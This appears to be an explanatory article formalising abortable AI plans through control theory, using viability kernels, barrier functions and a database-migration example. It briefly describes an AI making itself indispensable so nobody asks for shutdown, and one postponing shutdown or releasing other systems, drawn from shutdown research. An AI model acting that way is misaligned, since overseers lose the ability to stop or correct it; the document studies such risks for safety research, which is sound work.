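# Stating formally that a plan can be aborted safely: invariance, reachability and temporal logic

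## What an abortable plan is and how to model one

An abortable plan is one that its owner can call off at any point without leaving harm behind. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents do what people intend, but engineers faced the problem long before. Simply stopping is dangerous during some phases of a chemical plant's operation, and also when an office program is halfway through moving data. Control theorists, who study how to steer physical systems, and computer scientists who prove properties of programs have developed mathematics for stating the requirement exactly. Some of it describes regions that a system need never leave, some describes returning to a safe condition within a fixed time, and some consists of logical formulas about what keeps happening or always remains possible.

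Eliezer Yudkowsky's one-paragraph wiki page *Abortable plans*, which he last edited in March 2016, informally describes them as plans "which can readily be switched to having very low net impact on the world". In his example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and the AI starts by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and will do the painting. If the AI has a working shutdown button, pressing it makes the AI suspend itself to disk and do nothing more, but the machines already released may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves when given the order to abort.

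### The demands inside the definition

Yudkowsky's paragraph packs together several demands that a formal version has to treat separately.

The order to abort may come at any time, so a plan with a few good stopping points does not qualify if the stretches between them are hazardous. Formally, the condition must hold at every step of the plan.

The abort must also need little further action from the AI. Whoever calls off a plan has usually seen something go wrong and may no longer trust the AI that was carrying it out. A long and inventive clean-up would be a new plan carried out by that same AI. Yudkowsky's AI therefore puts the self-destruct mechanism into the machines when it builds them. In this sense, abortability depends on how the plan is prepared, and it is hard to add after the order to abort.

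An abort must also stop everything the plan set going, including things the agent did not make directly, such as the copies of copies in the car-painting story. Yudkowsky (2016) repeats the point in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research problems about AI systems that carry out limited tasks: the machines have to switch off as well as the AI. The same problem arises in ordinary software. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with many AI agents working side by side, combines the power to interrupt a single agent with reliable tracking of every sub-process that the agent may have started or handed to others. This tracking is needed to identify everything the abort must stop.

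Finally, Yudkowsky judges the plan and the abort together. If the agent carries out the first *t* steps of its plan and then runs the abort procedure, the combined impact must be small for every value of *t*. An abort can therefore pass this test by making large changes that undo the earlier steps, and can fail it by changing almost nothing and leaving a half-finished mess.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* has a second wording of the definition, which adds a requirement of speed. At any time, it must be possible to convert the plan "relatively quickly" into one with low impact. The original definition is therefore exact about *when* the abort must work, but it sets no number for how fast. It also assumes that a safe measure of low impact exists, and Yudkowsky lists the search for one among the open problems in the same document. The formal versions avoid this problem by replacing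 "low impact" with a set of acceptable states that a person writes down in advance. This makes the condition computable, but much of the difficulty then lies in choosing those states.

Ten years later, Conitzer (2026) reached similar demands from a different starting point in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. He proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off, so that a system capable enough to escape its confinement shuts itself down instead of doing anything worse. He wants it to do so "gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much". He worries that an AI might first release other powerful systems to ensure its own shutdown, or postpone the shutdown while it rearranges the world in preparation. He suggests making grace and speed part of the AI's objective, but concedes that these, like other objectives, are hard to specify precisely to an AI.

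### Halting and aborting

From here on, to *halt* means to take no further action, while whatever the agent has already started continues by itself. To *abort* means to carry out the actions that bring the world to a safe condition after someone has called off the plan. Either the agent or a separate routine may carry out these actions. The *abort routine* is the fixed procedure that runs when someone calls off the plan.

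Writing on AI shutdown often concentrates on halting and mentions aborting in passing. The LessWrong wiki page *shutdown problem* says that pressing the shutdown button should make the AI suspend itself safely to disk, and mentions safely aborting plans in progress only in a parenthesis, qualified by "possibly". Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* distinguishes the two more clearly. A utility function scores outcomes, and an agent tries to make that score as high as it can. One kind would make the agent switch itself off harmlessly. Another, which the page calls an abort utility function, would also make it safely wind up all its earlier plans and actions and keep its log files. Arbital rates the abort version as more difficult and recommends working on shutdown first.

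Halting an agent built on a language model already takes some care. The program around the model, usually called a harness, runs the tools that the model requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists conditions for a proper stop, including that once the harness has accepted the order to stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. One option it describes lets background work keep running, provided the model is told about it. These conditions limit what the agent starts next, but they don't repair a file that a tool has half rewritten.

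Industrial safety engineers have routinely made this distinction for decades. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machinery and what this means for AI, contrasts an escalator with a chemical plant. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, though an ordinary stop slows the steps gradually and an emergency stop can make riders fall. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a set order to reach a defined safe state. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 also distinguishes the two procedures. A category 0 stop, which is close to a halt as defined above, removes power immediately. A category 1 stop, which is close to an abort, brings the machine to rest under control before removing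 power.

In these plants, halting and aborting can also coincide. Perez notes that in a common fail-safe design, losing power or signal itself drives the process towards its safe state. Halting is enough there because the builders have put the abort routine into the equipment. Software agents seldom work in such surroundings. A halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the AI, the plants are still down, and their capacity returns only over days.

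The European Union's AI Act combines the two ideas in one phrase. It requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez observes that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to determine what counts as a safe state.

The closest thing to a mathematical definition in the shutdown literature is a condition called *caution*. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model a person who may ask an AI to shut down, an AI that decides whether to comply, the event of shutdown itself, which covers the AI and any subagents, and a number U for how well things turn out for the person, with zero as the neutral level. An agent is cautious if one can always shut it down without a loss:

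E[U, with shutdown imposed] ≥ 0

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. They add this condition to close a loophole. An agent might obey every request to shut down and still keep itself running, by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ever ask. A plan that does damage whenever it stops halfway has just this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Carey and Everitt keep caution apart from obedience, the agent's compliance with the request, and a plan can likewise be abortable on paper in the hands of an agent that ignores the order.

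Caution, unlike the conditions that control theorists use, depends on the average outcome. If shutting down an agent brings a gain of 1 in nineteen cases out of twenty and a loss of 10 in the other, the expected value is (19 − 10) / 20 = 0.45, so the agent counts as cautious although one shutdown in twenty does serious damage. Carey and Everitt assume that U already includes any aversion to risk, which would give the loss more weight. The other way to deal with such cases is to name the outcomes that must never occur and require that no course of events leads to them.

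### States, actions and runs

That second way needs a small vocabulary. A *state* is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, complete enough that nothing further about the past matters for what can happen next. In each state the agent has certain *actions* open to it, and doing nothing is always one of them. The environment may also make moves that the agent does not choose, such as a network failure or a gust of wind. These are *disturbances*. A *transition* leads from one state to the next:

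xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at time *t*, uₜ the agent's action, dₜ the disturbance, and f the rule that gives the next state. A *run* is the infinite sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … that results from all the choices of the agent and the environment. Runs are infinite for convenience, so when nothing more happens, the last state repeats.

In this model, a halt means that from some moment on the agent's action is always "do nothing", and f determines what happens next. An abort replaces the plan's remaining actions with those of the abort routine.

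*Failure states* are the states that the system must never enter, and every other state is *allowed*. The *safe set* contains only those allowed states in which people can leave the agent and everything it started alone without harm. From a state in the safe set, no disturbance may carry the system into a failure state if the agent does nothing from then on. This condition can be calculated from the system's transitions, but it is not sufficient, because a system can do harm by staying forever in a state that is not a failure state. Someone who understands the system's purpose therefore has to judge which states it can acceptably remain in. Many papers in control theory instead use "safe set" for a region in which an active controller can keep the system, which does not guarantee safety once the controller stops acting.

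### An example: moving an orders database

Suppose a firm asks a software agent to move its customer orders from an old database to a new one. The agent copies the data, lets both databases take orders for a while, switches over to the new one, and finally deletes the old one.

| State | Situation | Time to undo (back to A) | What follows if the agent halts | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
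| A | Old database in use | Nothing to undo | Business as usual | Yes |
| B | Orders frozen while the agent copies the data | 2 minutes | Orders stay frozen | No |
| C | Orders split between the two databases; finishing the move takes 5 minutes and leads to D | 12 minutes | Records become corrupt after 15 minutes in C (state F) | No |
| D | New database in use, old one kept | 30 minutes | Business as usual | Yes |
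| E | Old database deleted | No undo exists | Business as usual | Yes |
| F | Records corrupt | – | Failure state | No |

The letters are shorthand. "C" alone is too coarse to be a state, because minute 1 and minute 14 of C have quite different futures. The full state also records how many minutes the orders have been split and how far an undo or a finish has progressed. For example, "minute 5 of C, finish two minutes along" and "minute 5 of C, nothing begun" are different states.

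One time step is one minute, the durations in the table are exact, and there are no disturbances. The agent or an abort routine has to carry out the steps of an undo or a finish minute by minute, so neither operation continues after a halt. Orders continue to be split, however, because the firm's website keeps sending them to both places. The 15-minute clock keeps running during an undo or a finish, and an operation that ends exactly at minute 15 is in time. An agent or abort routine that switches between undoing and finishing starts the new operation from the beginning.

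The agent plans to spend the first three minutes of C checking that the two databases agree, start finishing at minute 3 and reach D at minute 8. If nothing interrupts it, the run goes through A, B, C, D and E in order and never comes near the limit.

Suppose someone calls off the move at minute 2 of C. If the agent halts, orders keep going to both databases for another thirteen minutes, and the records become corrupt. If the agent undoes its work instead, the old database is back in sole use at minute 14, one minute before the records would become corrupt. Halting at minute 6 is just as bad. The agent is three minutes into finishing the move and needs only two more, but nobody carries out the remaining steps, and the system reaches F nine minutes later. While the orders are split, the firm depends on the agent in the way that Carey and Everitt's caution condition rules out.

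B is harmful in a different way, because an agent that halts there leaves the firm unable to sell anything. Frozen orders do not corrupt any records, so halting in B never causes a failure in the model's sense. A test that looked only for F would therefore pass B as harmless.

### What every formal version has to settle

The example leaves open some choices, and the conditions that mathematicians have proposed differ mainly in how they make them.

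One problem is deciding which states count as safe. At minute 5 of C, an undo would run until minute 17, too late to save the records. Finishing, already two minutes along, would take three more and end in D. The move is therefore still abortable if D is acceptable, but not if the firm called it off because the new database is faulty and only A will do. The problem is sharper in E, which belongs to the safe set because the firm can leave everything alone there, even though the old database is gone for good. By Yudkowsky's standard of low net impact, a plan that has reached E can probably no longer be aborted. Some effects also outlast the agent without appearing in any of the model's states.

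A formal version also needs a deadline for completing the abort, because without one a plan whose abort takes a year would satisfy it. An undo takes 2 minutes from B and 30 from D, and whether 30 minutes is acceptable depends on why someone gave the order to abort. Someone has to choose the time limit and decide whether it starts when the order comes or when the system leaves the safe set.

The remaining choice is who or what returns the system to a safe state. Undoing the split takes twelve minutes. If the agent does it, the guarantee holds only while the agent functions and obeys. If a separate routine does it, that routine needs its own access to both databases and information about how far the agent got. If the firm requires that a halt alone be enough, as in a plant where losing power brings the process to rest, this plan does not meet that requirement from the moment it freezes the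 first order until it reaches D.

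## Control-invariant sets: failure can always be avoided

In the weakest formal sense, a plan is abortable if the agent can avoid failure now and at every later moment. The agent doesn't have to return to a particular place or meet a deadline. Control theorists express this using sets of states that a system never has to leave.

### Two kinds of invariance

A *controller* is a fixed rule that picks an action in each state, and "always do nothing" is one such rule. A set S is *forward-invariant* under a controller k if a system that starts in S and follows k never leaves S. Without disturbances, this means:

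for every x in S: f(x, k(x)) is in S

A set is *control-invariant* if every state in it offers at least one action that keeps the system inside:

for every x in S there is an action u such that f(x, u) is in S

The second condition constrains only the next step, but it covers the whole future because the next state is also in S, where such an action is again available. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) explain in *On the Degree of Safety* that control invariance concerns whether a suitable controller exists, while forward invariance is a property of the system under one particular controller. A halted agent is a system under a particular controller that does nothing.

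If the allowed states always formed a control-invariant set, an agent could stay out of trouble simply by never stepping into a failure state. They seldom do. *SafeSpace* (2026), which deals with machines whose motors and brakes have limits, notes that the constraints that come with a practical problem are generally not control-invariant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, work out why for a car driving straight at a wall. Let p be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it, and 1 the strongest possible braking. Every state in which the car has not hit the wall is allowed. But stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so the car can avoid the wall only if

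v² ≤ 2p

At distance 8 from the wall, a car travelling at speed 4 can just stop. At speed 5 it needs a distance of 12.5 to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The state is still allowed because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

Sometimes the allowed set is itself control-invariant. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) describes a spacecraft whose speed limit tightens as it approaches another craft. Its thrusters are strong enough to keep it within that limit everywhere in the region studied, so it can always stay in the allowed set.

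*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use "safe states" inconsistently. It applies the phrase to every state that is not a failure, so a car on a slope too steep for its engine counts as safe even though it is bound to crash. Hobbs and colleagues instead reserve "safe set" for a forward-invariant set.

### Computing the viability kernel

The *viability kernel* is the largest control-invariant set of allowed states. A largest one exists because the union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant. The allowed states outside the kernel are the doomed ones, such as the car's state at speed 5.

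When the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds the kernel. It starts with all the allowed states and repeatedly deletes every state from which no action leads back into the current list:

K₀ = all allowed states

Kᵢ₊₁ = the states x in Kᵢ for which some action u puts f(x, u) in Kᵢ

The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) prove in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* that a version of it, in which the action must also work against every disturbance, ends at the largest control-invariant set. The procedure must end because every round before the last deletes at least one state. It also never deletes a state that belongs to a control-invariant set S of allowed states. Each state in S has an action leading back into S, so no state in S qualifies for deletion while all of S is still on the list.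 The final list therefore contains every such set S, and it is itself control-invariant because the last round found a suitable action for each state.

In the orders database, the only failure state is F, in which the records are corrupt. No round removes A, B, D or E, because an agent that does nothing in one of those states stays there. All the removals happen in C, where the agent must complete a twelve-minute undo or a five-minute finish by minute 15. In the table, "work left" means the minutes remaining in the current undo or finish. If the agent has started neither, work left is five minutes, because a finish is the quickest way out.

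| Round | States deleted |
|---|---|
| 1 | Minute 14 of C, with more than 1 minute of work left |
| 2 | Minute 13 of C, with more than 2 minutes of work left |
| 3 | Minute 12 of C, with more than 3 minutes of work left |
| 4 | Minute 11 of C, with more than 4 minutes of work left |
| 5 | None |

With nothing under way, the agent cannot avoid failure from minute 11 to minute 14. At minute 10 it can still start finishing and reach D at minute 15, just in time. The kernel is therefore A, B, D, E, all of C up to minute 10, and the later states of C in which a finish begun by minute 10 or an undo begun by minute 3 is still on schedule.

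The boundary of the kernel is the point of no return. An agent that has begun neither operation crosses it between minutes 10 and 11, though the records remain intact for the next four minutes. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that forbidding a controller to enter a failure state at the next step isn't enough, because the controller may reach a state where failure at the next step is unavoidable. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018), a simulated hopping robot passes the point of no return when the top of its hop falls below 0.675 on the study's normalised scale. From there each hop can only be lower than the last, until the robot falls. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a run that has left the kernel can return only by passing through a failure.

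The procedure must examine every state, and the number of states grows steeply with the number of quantities that describe the system. A grid with 1,000 values for each of three quantities has a billion cells. Sonmez and colleagues compute invariant sets on grids of that size in under 50 milliseconds, and on grids of 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes. They do this by exploiting an ordering among the states, which many systems do not have. For example, if a car can safely follow another at a certain gap and speed, it can also do so with a larger gap or at a lower speed. The program therefore needs to store only one threshold for each column of the grid, which it finds by repeatedly halving the search interval.

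For systems that move continuously, a grid is also an approximation. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes an algorithm by Saint-Pierre whose result approaches the true kernel as the grid and time step become finer. But *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that, at any fixed resolution, the computed kernel may include states from which failure is unavoidable.

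### Checking a plan one step at a time

Checking a plan is easy once the kernel is known. Before each action, the agent or a separate filter computes the next state and allows the action only if that state is in the kernel. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) trims a list of state–action pairs instead of a list of states, which directly gives a table of permitted actions. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) uses sets from the same kind of iteration to monitor a mission as it runs.

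Each check covers a single step, but checking every step protects the system forever, because a permitted step always leaves another permitted step available. The check is also as lenient as possible. A run that never fails stays in the kernel, so the filter blocks only actions that make failure certain. The agent's plan for the database passes because it starts to finish at minute 3, seven minutes before it would have to.

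The kernel condition thus applies at every step, as Yudkowsky's definition requires. Preparation matters under this condition, since an agent may have to reject an action now because of what that action would leave it unable to do ten steps later.

### Control barrier functions

A car moves continuously, so there is no single "next state" to look up. Control theorists instead describe a region by a function h that is positive inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, a system without any choice of action stays in such a region exactly when h is not falling at any point of the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern extension to systems with a choice. A function h is a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

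dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the region h may fall quickly, near the boundary only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. A filter can then take the action that the agent wants and alter it by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality.

For the car approaching the wall, the kernel is the set of states where h ≥ 0, with h = 2p − v². If the car's acceleration is u, then dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). Full braking, u = −1, keeps h constant, and with anything weaker h decreases. A driver who reaches the boundary, h = 0, must therefore brake fully to stay in the kernel.

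Finding a valid h is hard when brakes or thrusters have limits, as *Braking within Barriers* (2025) points out. A larger h also does not mean a safer state. Lin and colleagues prove that one can change h to any positive values at any finite number of interior points and still have a valid barrier function for the same region. With some sets of actions, a function can even pass the test when the system cannot stay in the region. In a counterexample from *Viscosity CBFs* (2025), a point at the side of a disc can only move up or down at full speed, and either move takes it out of the disc. It cannot stand still, which would keep it inside. The function still passes the test because both moves start out tangent to the edge.

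### Finishing the plan counts as an escape

The kernel contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure, by whatever means. From minute 4 of C, if no undo is under way, the agent can save the records only by finishing the move. So if the firm calls off the move at minute 5, the agent can continue to D as planned without failing any check, even though it has not aborted the move.

A filter can make matters worse. At minute 9, with nothing under way, it allows the agent to wait, start to finish, or even start an undo that it can never complete, because the agent could still finish later in all three cases. At minute 10 the filter blocks everything except starting to finish, so it would force the agent to carry out a plan that its owner had called off.

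*Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) designs a dashboard display for a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow. It derives advice such as "slow to stop", "accelerate", "accelerate or brake" and "unsafe" from computed invariant sets. In its example, the car brakes at up to 4 m/s² and may not exceed 24 m/s, the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, the light stays yellow for 4 seconds, and the junction is 10 metres long. A car at the speed limit therefore needs 108 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres away when the light changes, it can't stop in time, but it clears the junction in just under 3 seconds. At 95 metres it can neither stop nor get across before the light turns red. Continuing is a good response for the driver at 60 metres, because the only thing to avoid is being in the junction on red, but it is a poor one for someone who has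 called off a plan because of where the plan leads.

If the firm will accept only the old database, it can fix this by shrinking the set of allowed states: it counts D and E as failures and runs the deletions again. Only an undo then avoids failure. The new kernel consists of A, B, C up to minute 3, and the later states in which an undo begun by minute 3 is still on schedule. The agent leaves this kernel if it follows its plan to start finishing at minute 3. Starting earlier would not quite help, because an agent that begins to finish on entering C still has one minute to go at minute 4, and an undo started then would end at minute 16.

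No successful move can pass the stricter check to the end, because D itself now counts as a failure. But the firm can use the check to decide where the agent must ask for a final confirmation. The check also shows that if better preparation cut the undo from twelve minutes to eleven, an agent that started finishing immediately could still turn back at any point before the switch to D. The firm might also accept finishing first and then undoing the whole move from D, which takes another 30 minutes. Whether that counts as an abort depends on the deadline.

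Even when the allowed states are chosen carefully, a system can be in the kernel and have no way back. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model spaceship that hovers over the ground and has five states, the fifth being a crash. The kernel is {1, 2, 3}. In state 3, only one action keeps the ship from crashing, and the ship can never return to states 1 and 2. In state 4, the ship has not crashed yet but can't avoid crashing. State E in the database example corresponds to state 3, so a firm that wants to keep the move reversible has to forbid E explicitly.

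### Waiting for ever also passes

Frozen orders don't corrupt records, so an agent can wait in B forever without leaving the kernel, although the firm sells nothing in the meantime. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction between safety and liveness to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. A *safety* property requires that bad things do not happen, and a *liveness* property requires that good things eventually do. Invariance is a safety property, and eventually resuming business is a liveness property.

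The same gap appears in working controllers. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites an earlier finding about controllers that combine a barrier function with the pursuit of a goal. The two aims can conflict, leaving the system stuck on the boundary of its region, where it remains safe but does not reach the goal.

Adding a clock to the state handles the simplest case. If the firm can't go without orders for more than ten minutes, the clock records how long the freeze has lasted, and still being in B at minute 10 counts as a failure. The deletion procedure then removes the late minutes of B, so an agent that is far from finishing the copy must start the two-minute undo by minute 8. The clock protects only against delays that somebody thought to time. An agent could also easily stay within the limit while keeping orders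 frozen for most of the day, by repeatedly freezing them for ten minutes and releasing them for one.

### An agent that has halted can't steer

Control invariance guarantees that a suitable action exists in every state, but someone still has to carry it out. This matters in C, where the agent can save the records at any time up to minute 10 but can never halt without corrupting them.

For the car, the two conditions give different safe sets. If the driver may brake, the car can avoid the wall whenever v² ≤ 2p. If the car keeps rolling at constant speed, it avoids the wall only when v ≤ 0, which means that it is standing still or moving away. From every other state in the kernel, it avoids the wall only if the driver brakes.

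Matni and Oishi, in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, separate such cases for machines that a person and an automatic system steer together. In their example, a vehicle at position 4 moves at speed 3 towards a limit at position 5. The automatic system can slow it at a rate of 3, which takes a distance of 1.5, so the vehicle overshoots if the person does nothing. If the person also brakes equally hard, the stopping distance is 0.75 and the vehicle stays within bounds. Matni and Oishi compute one region in which the automatic system can keep the vehicle within bounds alone and a larger one in which it may need the person's help. The smaller region is the relevant one for a software agent that someone may switch off. Here the agent corresponds to the person, and whatever keeps running after a halt corresponds to the automatic system.

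The condition suited to a halt is therefore forward invariance under "do nothing". A parked car meets it. Dunlap and colleagues describe elliptical paths around the other spacecraft on which their craft stays forever without using fuel. An aeroplane has no equivalent, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly circles in a safe area, which still requires a pilot or autopilot.

In the database example, A, B, D and E are forward-invariant under "do nothing", but no state of C is. Removing B, because nobody should leave orders frozen, gives the safe set from the original table. Requiring the agent to stay in this set at every step would rule out the move altogether, so the firm has to change what happens when the agent does nothing. Suppose the firm schedules a job on its own server that starts finishing the move at minute 10 if orders are still split. If the agent halts in C before minute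 10, the system still reaches D by itself at minute 15. If the firm wants to return to A instead, the job must start the undo by minute 3, and the agent must not start finishing the move until the firm has given its final approval.

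## Return to a safe set within a fixed time

An agent can stay in the viability kernel forever and still be unable to reach a state in which people could leave it unattended. A stricter condition requires that, at every step of the plan, the agent or an abort routine can bring the system into the safe set within a fixed number of steps T without entering a failure state.

### The backward reachable set

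The states from which such a return is possible form the *backward reachable set* of the safe set. If Σ stands for the safe set, then

R(T) = all allowed states from which at most T actions can lead into Σ through allowed states only

When the number of states is finite, a program can find this set by working backwards from Σ:

R(0) = Σ

R(i+1) = R(i), plus every allowed state x for which some action u puts f(x, u) in R(i)

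This procedure starts with the safe set and adds states to it, whereas the procedure for the kernel starts with all the allowed states and deletes some. The round in which a state is added is the shortest time in which the system can return from that state. If there are disturbances, a state can be added only if some action available there leads into R(i), the set built so far, whatever the environment does.

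For the orders database, the shortest return times along the agent's planned run are these, in minutes:

| Point in the plan | Return to A, D or E | Return to A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, old database in use | 0 | 0 |
| B, orders frozen | 2 | 2 |
| C, minutes 0 to 3, finish not begun | 5 | 12 |
| C, minute 4, finish one minute along | 4 | 34 |
| C, minute 7, finish four minutes along | 1 | 31 |
| D, new database in use | 0 | 30 |
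| E, old database deleted | 0 | No return |

If the firm accepts any of the three safe states, a deadline of 5 minutes is enough for the whole plan. If it accepts only A, the return time rises from 12 minutes to 34 as soon as the agent has spent a minute on finishing. By then an undo would come too late, so the agent has to complete the move and then undo all of it from D. An agent that had begun nothing by minute 4 would need the full 35 minutes. Once the agent deletes the old database, it can no longer return to A.

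A plan can also fail the condition for a while and then meet it again. If A is the only acceptable state and the deadline is 30 minutes, the agent meets the condition up to minute 3 of C, fails it from minute 4 to minute 7, and meets it again in D. The whole plan fails, because the order to abort may come at minute 5.

### Recurrence and availability

The condition that the safe set be within reach at every step is *availability*. It is easy to confuse with *recurrence*, under which the run itself must be back in the safe set at least once in every period of length T:

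Recurrence within T: for every time t, the run is in Σ at some time after t and no later than t + T

Availability within T: for every time t, the state xₜ is in R(T)

Recurrence describes what the plan does without intervention, whereas availability describes what would be possible if someone intervened. An example from *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. A four-rotor drone moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 in either direction. It can determine its position x only where sin x is not negative, that is, between 0 and π, between 2π and 3π, and so on. It must never go longer than π without visiting one of these stretches. It starts at 0, and its goal is at 9π/2. A controller that keeps the drone in the first stretch satisfies the requirement, but the drone never reaches the goal. Recurrence allows it to cross the gaps, each of which takes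 exactly π at full speed.

In the middle of a gap, however, the nearest stretch is only π/2 away, so the drone can get back within π/2. If it hovers there forever, it can always return but never does.

The orders database behaves similarly. If the copying takes 7 minutes and the agent spends another 8 minutes in C, it is away from the safe set for 15 minutes. The plan is therefore not recurrent within 5 minutes, even though the agent could return to the safe set within 5 minutes at any point.

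With a longer period of 16 minutes, the plan is recurrent, but the run returns to the safe set by finishing the move, which gives the owner no way to call it off. If the firm's only abort routine is an undo and the order to abort comes at minute 5 of C, the records become corrupt. Without disturbances, a recurrent run that avoids failure shows that the safe set can be reached, but the route it shows is the plan itself. A plan is therefore abortable when the safe set is available by a route that the owner accepts as an abort.

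Recurrence is still useful because it limits how long an agent can stay outside the safe set. An agent that leaves orders frozen all day is never more than two minutes from the safe set, so it meets the availability condition even though the firm sells nothing. The time limit rules out this behavior without anyone having to issue a command.

### When a set can be recurrent

A set is *controlled T-recurrent* if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps returning the system to the set, each time within T. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that a closed set (one that includes its boundary) has this property exactly when it lies inside its own backward reachable set. Their backward reachable set omits the clause about failure states, so a return flight that hits a building would still count. It also counts only returns that take some time, so a state does not qualify just by already being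 in the set.

For one direction of the proof, if the run from a state keeps returning within T, it returns a first time, so the state is in the backward reachable set. For the other direction, suppose every state in the set has a sequence of actions that leads back within T. After each return, the system is again in a state with such a sequence, so joining the sequences produces a run that keeps returning. In continuous time, the returns might accumulate at some finite time. But because the set is closed, the system is in the set at that time too, and the construction can continue from there.

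Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, handle the same difficulty more neatly for systems that follow one fixed rule. They pick the latest return within each window of length T. If these returns accumulated at some moment, that moment would be a later return inside one of the windows, contradicting the choice of the latest one.

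The theorem is about states inside the set, but an order to abort matters most when the system is outside it. The database's safe set passes the theorem's test for every T of at least a minute, because an agent in A, D or E can do nothing and still be there a minute later. Passing the test doesn't show whether the agent can return to the set from B or C. To show that a plan can be aborted safely, someone has to check the states it passes through.

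Recurrence can, however, protect against failure. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, start from the barrier functions of control theory, which limit how fast a quantity h may fall at each instant. They relax this limit so that it has to hold only at some moment t within the next τ units of time:

e^(γt) · h(state at t) ≥ h(state now), where γ > 0

A system that starts with h ≥ 0 can then be steered back to h ≥ 0 within τ, even if h becomes negative in between. If the system also takes more than τ to reach failure from any state in the set where h ≥ 0, a run that always returns within τ cannot fail. The set doesn't have to be invariant or even connected, and under mild conditions the distance to its boundary can serve as h. Such a set is therefore much easier to find than an ordinary barrier function.

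The proof requires that failure be unreachable within τ, whatever actions are chosen. Liu and Mallada's written definition excludes only the states from which failure within τ is unavoidable. This is too weak, because a run could enter a failure state and still return on time.

Once the agent freezes the orders, the database records cannot become corrupt for 22 minutes, seven for the copying and fifteen in C. A move that starts in A and returns to the safe set within 20 minutes therefore cannot corrupt them, and showing this does not require computing the kernel.

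### Why a timed return rules out failure for ever

Availability covers only the next T steps, but it protects the system indefinitely if the safe set is control-invariant, because R(T) is then control-invariant too.

- If x is in Σ, some action leads to another state in Σ, and all of Σ belongs to R(T).
- If x is outside Σ, there is a sequence of k actions, with k at most T, that leads into Σ through allowed states. After the first of these actions, k − 1 remain, so the next state is also in R(T).

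Every state in R(T) thus has an action that keeps the system in R(T). Since R(T) contains only allowed states, it lies inside the viability kernel. A plan that can always return to the safe set in time can therefore always avoid failure.

The argument depends on what happens after the system returns to Σ. A car approaching a wall at speed 5 from distance 8 will soon reach distance 6, but that makes it no safer, because it can't stay there. If Σ is a safe set as defined at the outset, the system remains safe after returning even if the agent does nothing.

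The converse fails, as state B shows. The agent can wait there forever without leaving the kernel, but B is in the region of return only because a two-minute undo exists. With a one-minute deadline, B would be outside that region but still in the kernel. If the agent lost its connection to both databases during the freeze, and nothing else could reach them, the records would stay intact but no deadline would be long enough for a return.

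### Backup controllers and backup sets

Computing all of R(T) means considering every possible sequence of actions from every state, which is seldom feasible for a system with many variables. Control engineers therefore often decide in advance how the system will return to the safe set. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a *backup set* as a control-invariant set of allowed states, typically a small region around a point of rest, and a *backup controller* as a rule that keeps the system in that set once it is there. The same rule also has to bring the system in from outside, so it serves as the abort routine.

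To check a state, a program simulates the backup controller for a time T. The state passes if the simulated system stays among the allowed states and ends in the backup set. According to a theorem in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021), the states that pass form a control-invariant set that contains the backup set. A filter can then let the ordinary controller act without interference as long as the system stays in this larger set. Simulating beyond T is unnecessary because the backup controller keeps the system in the backup set from time T onward, as *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) proves.

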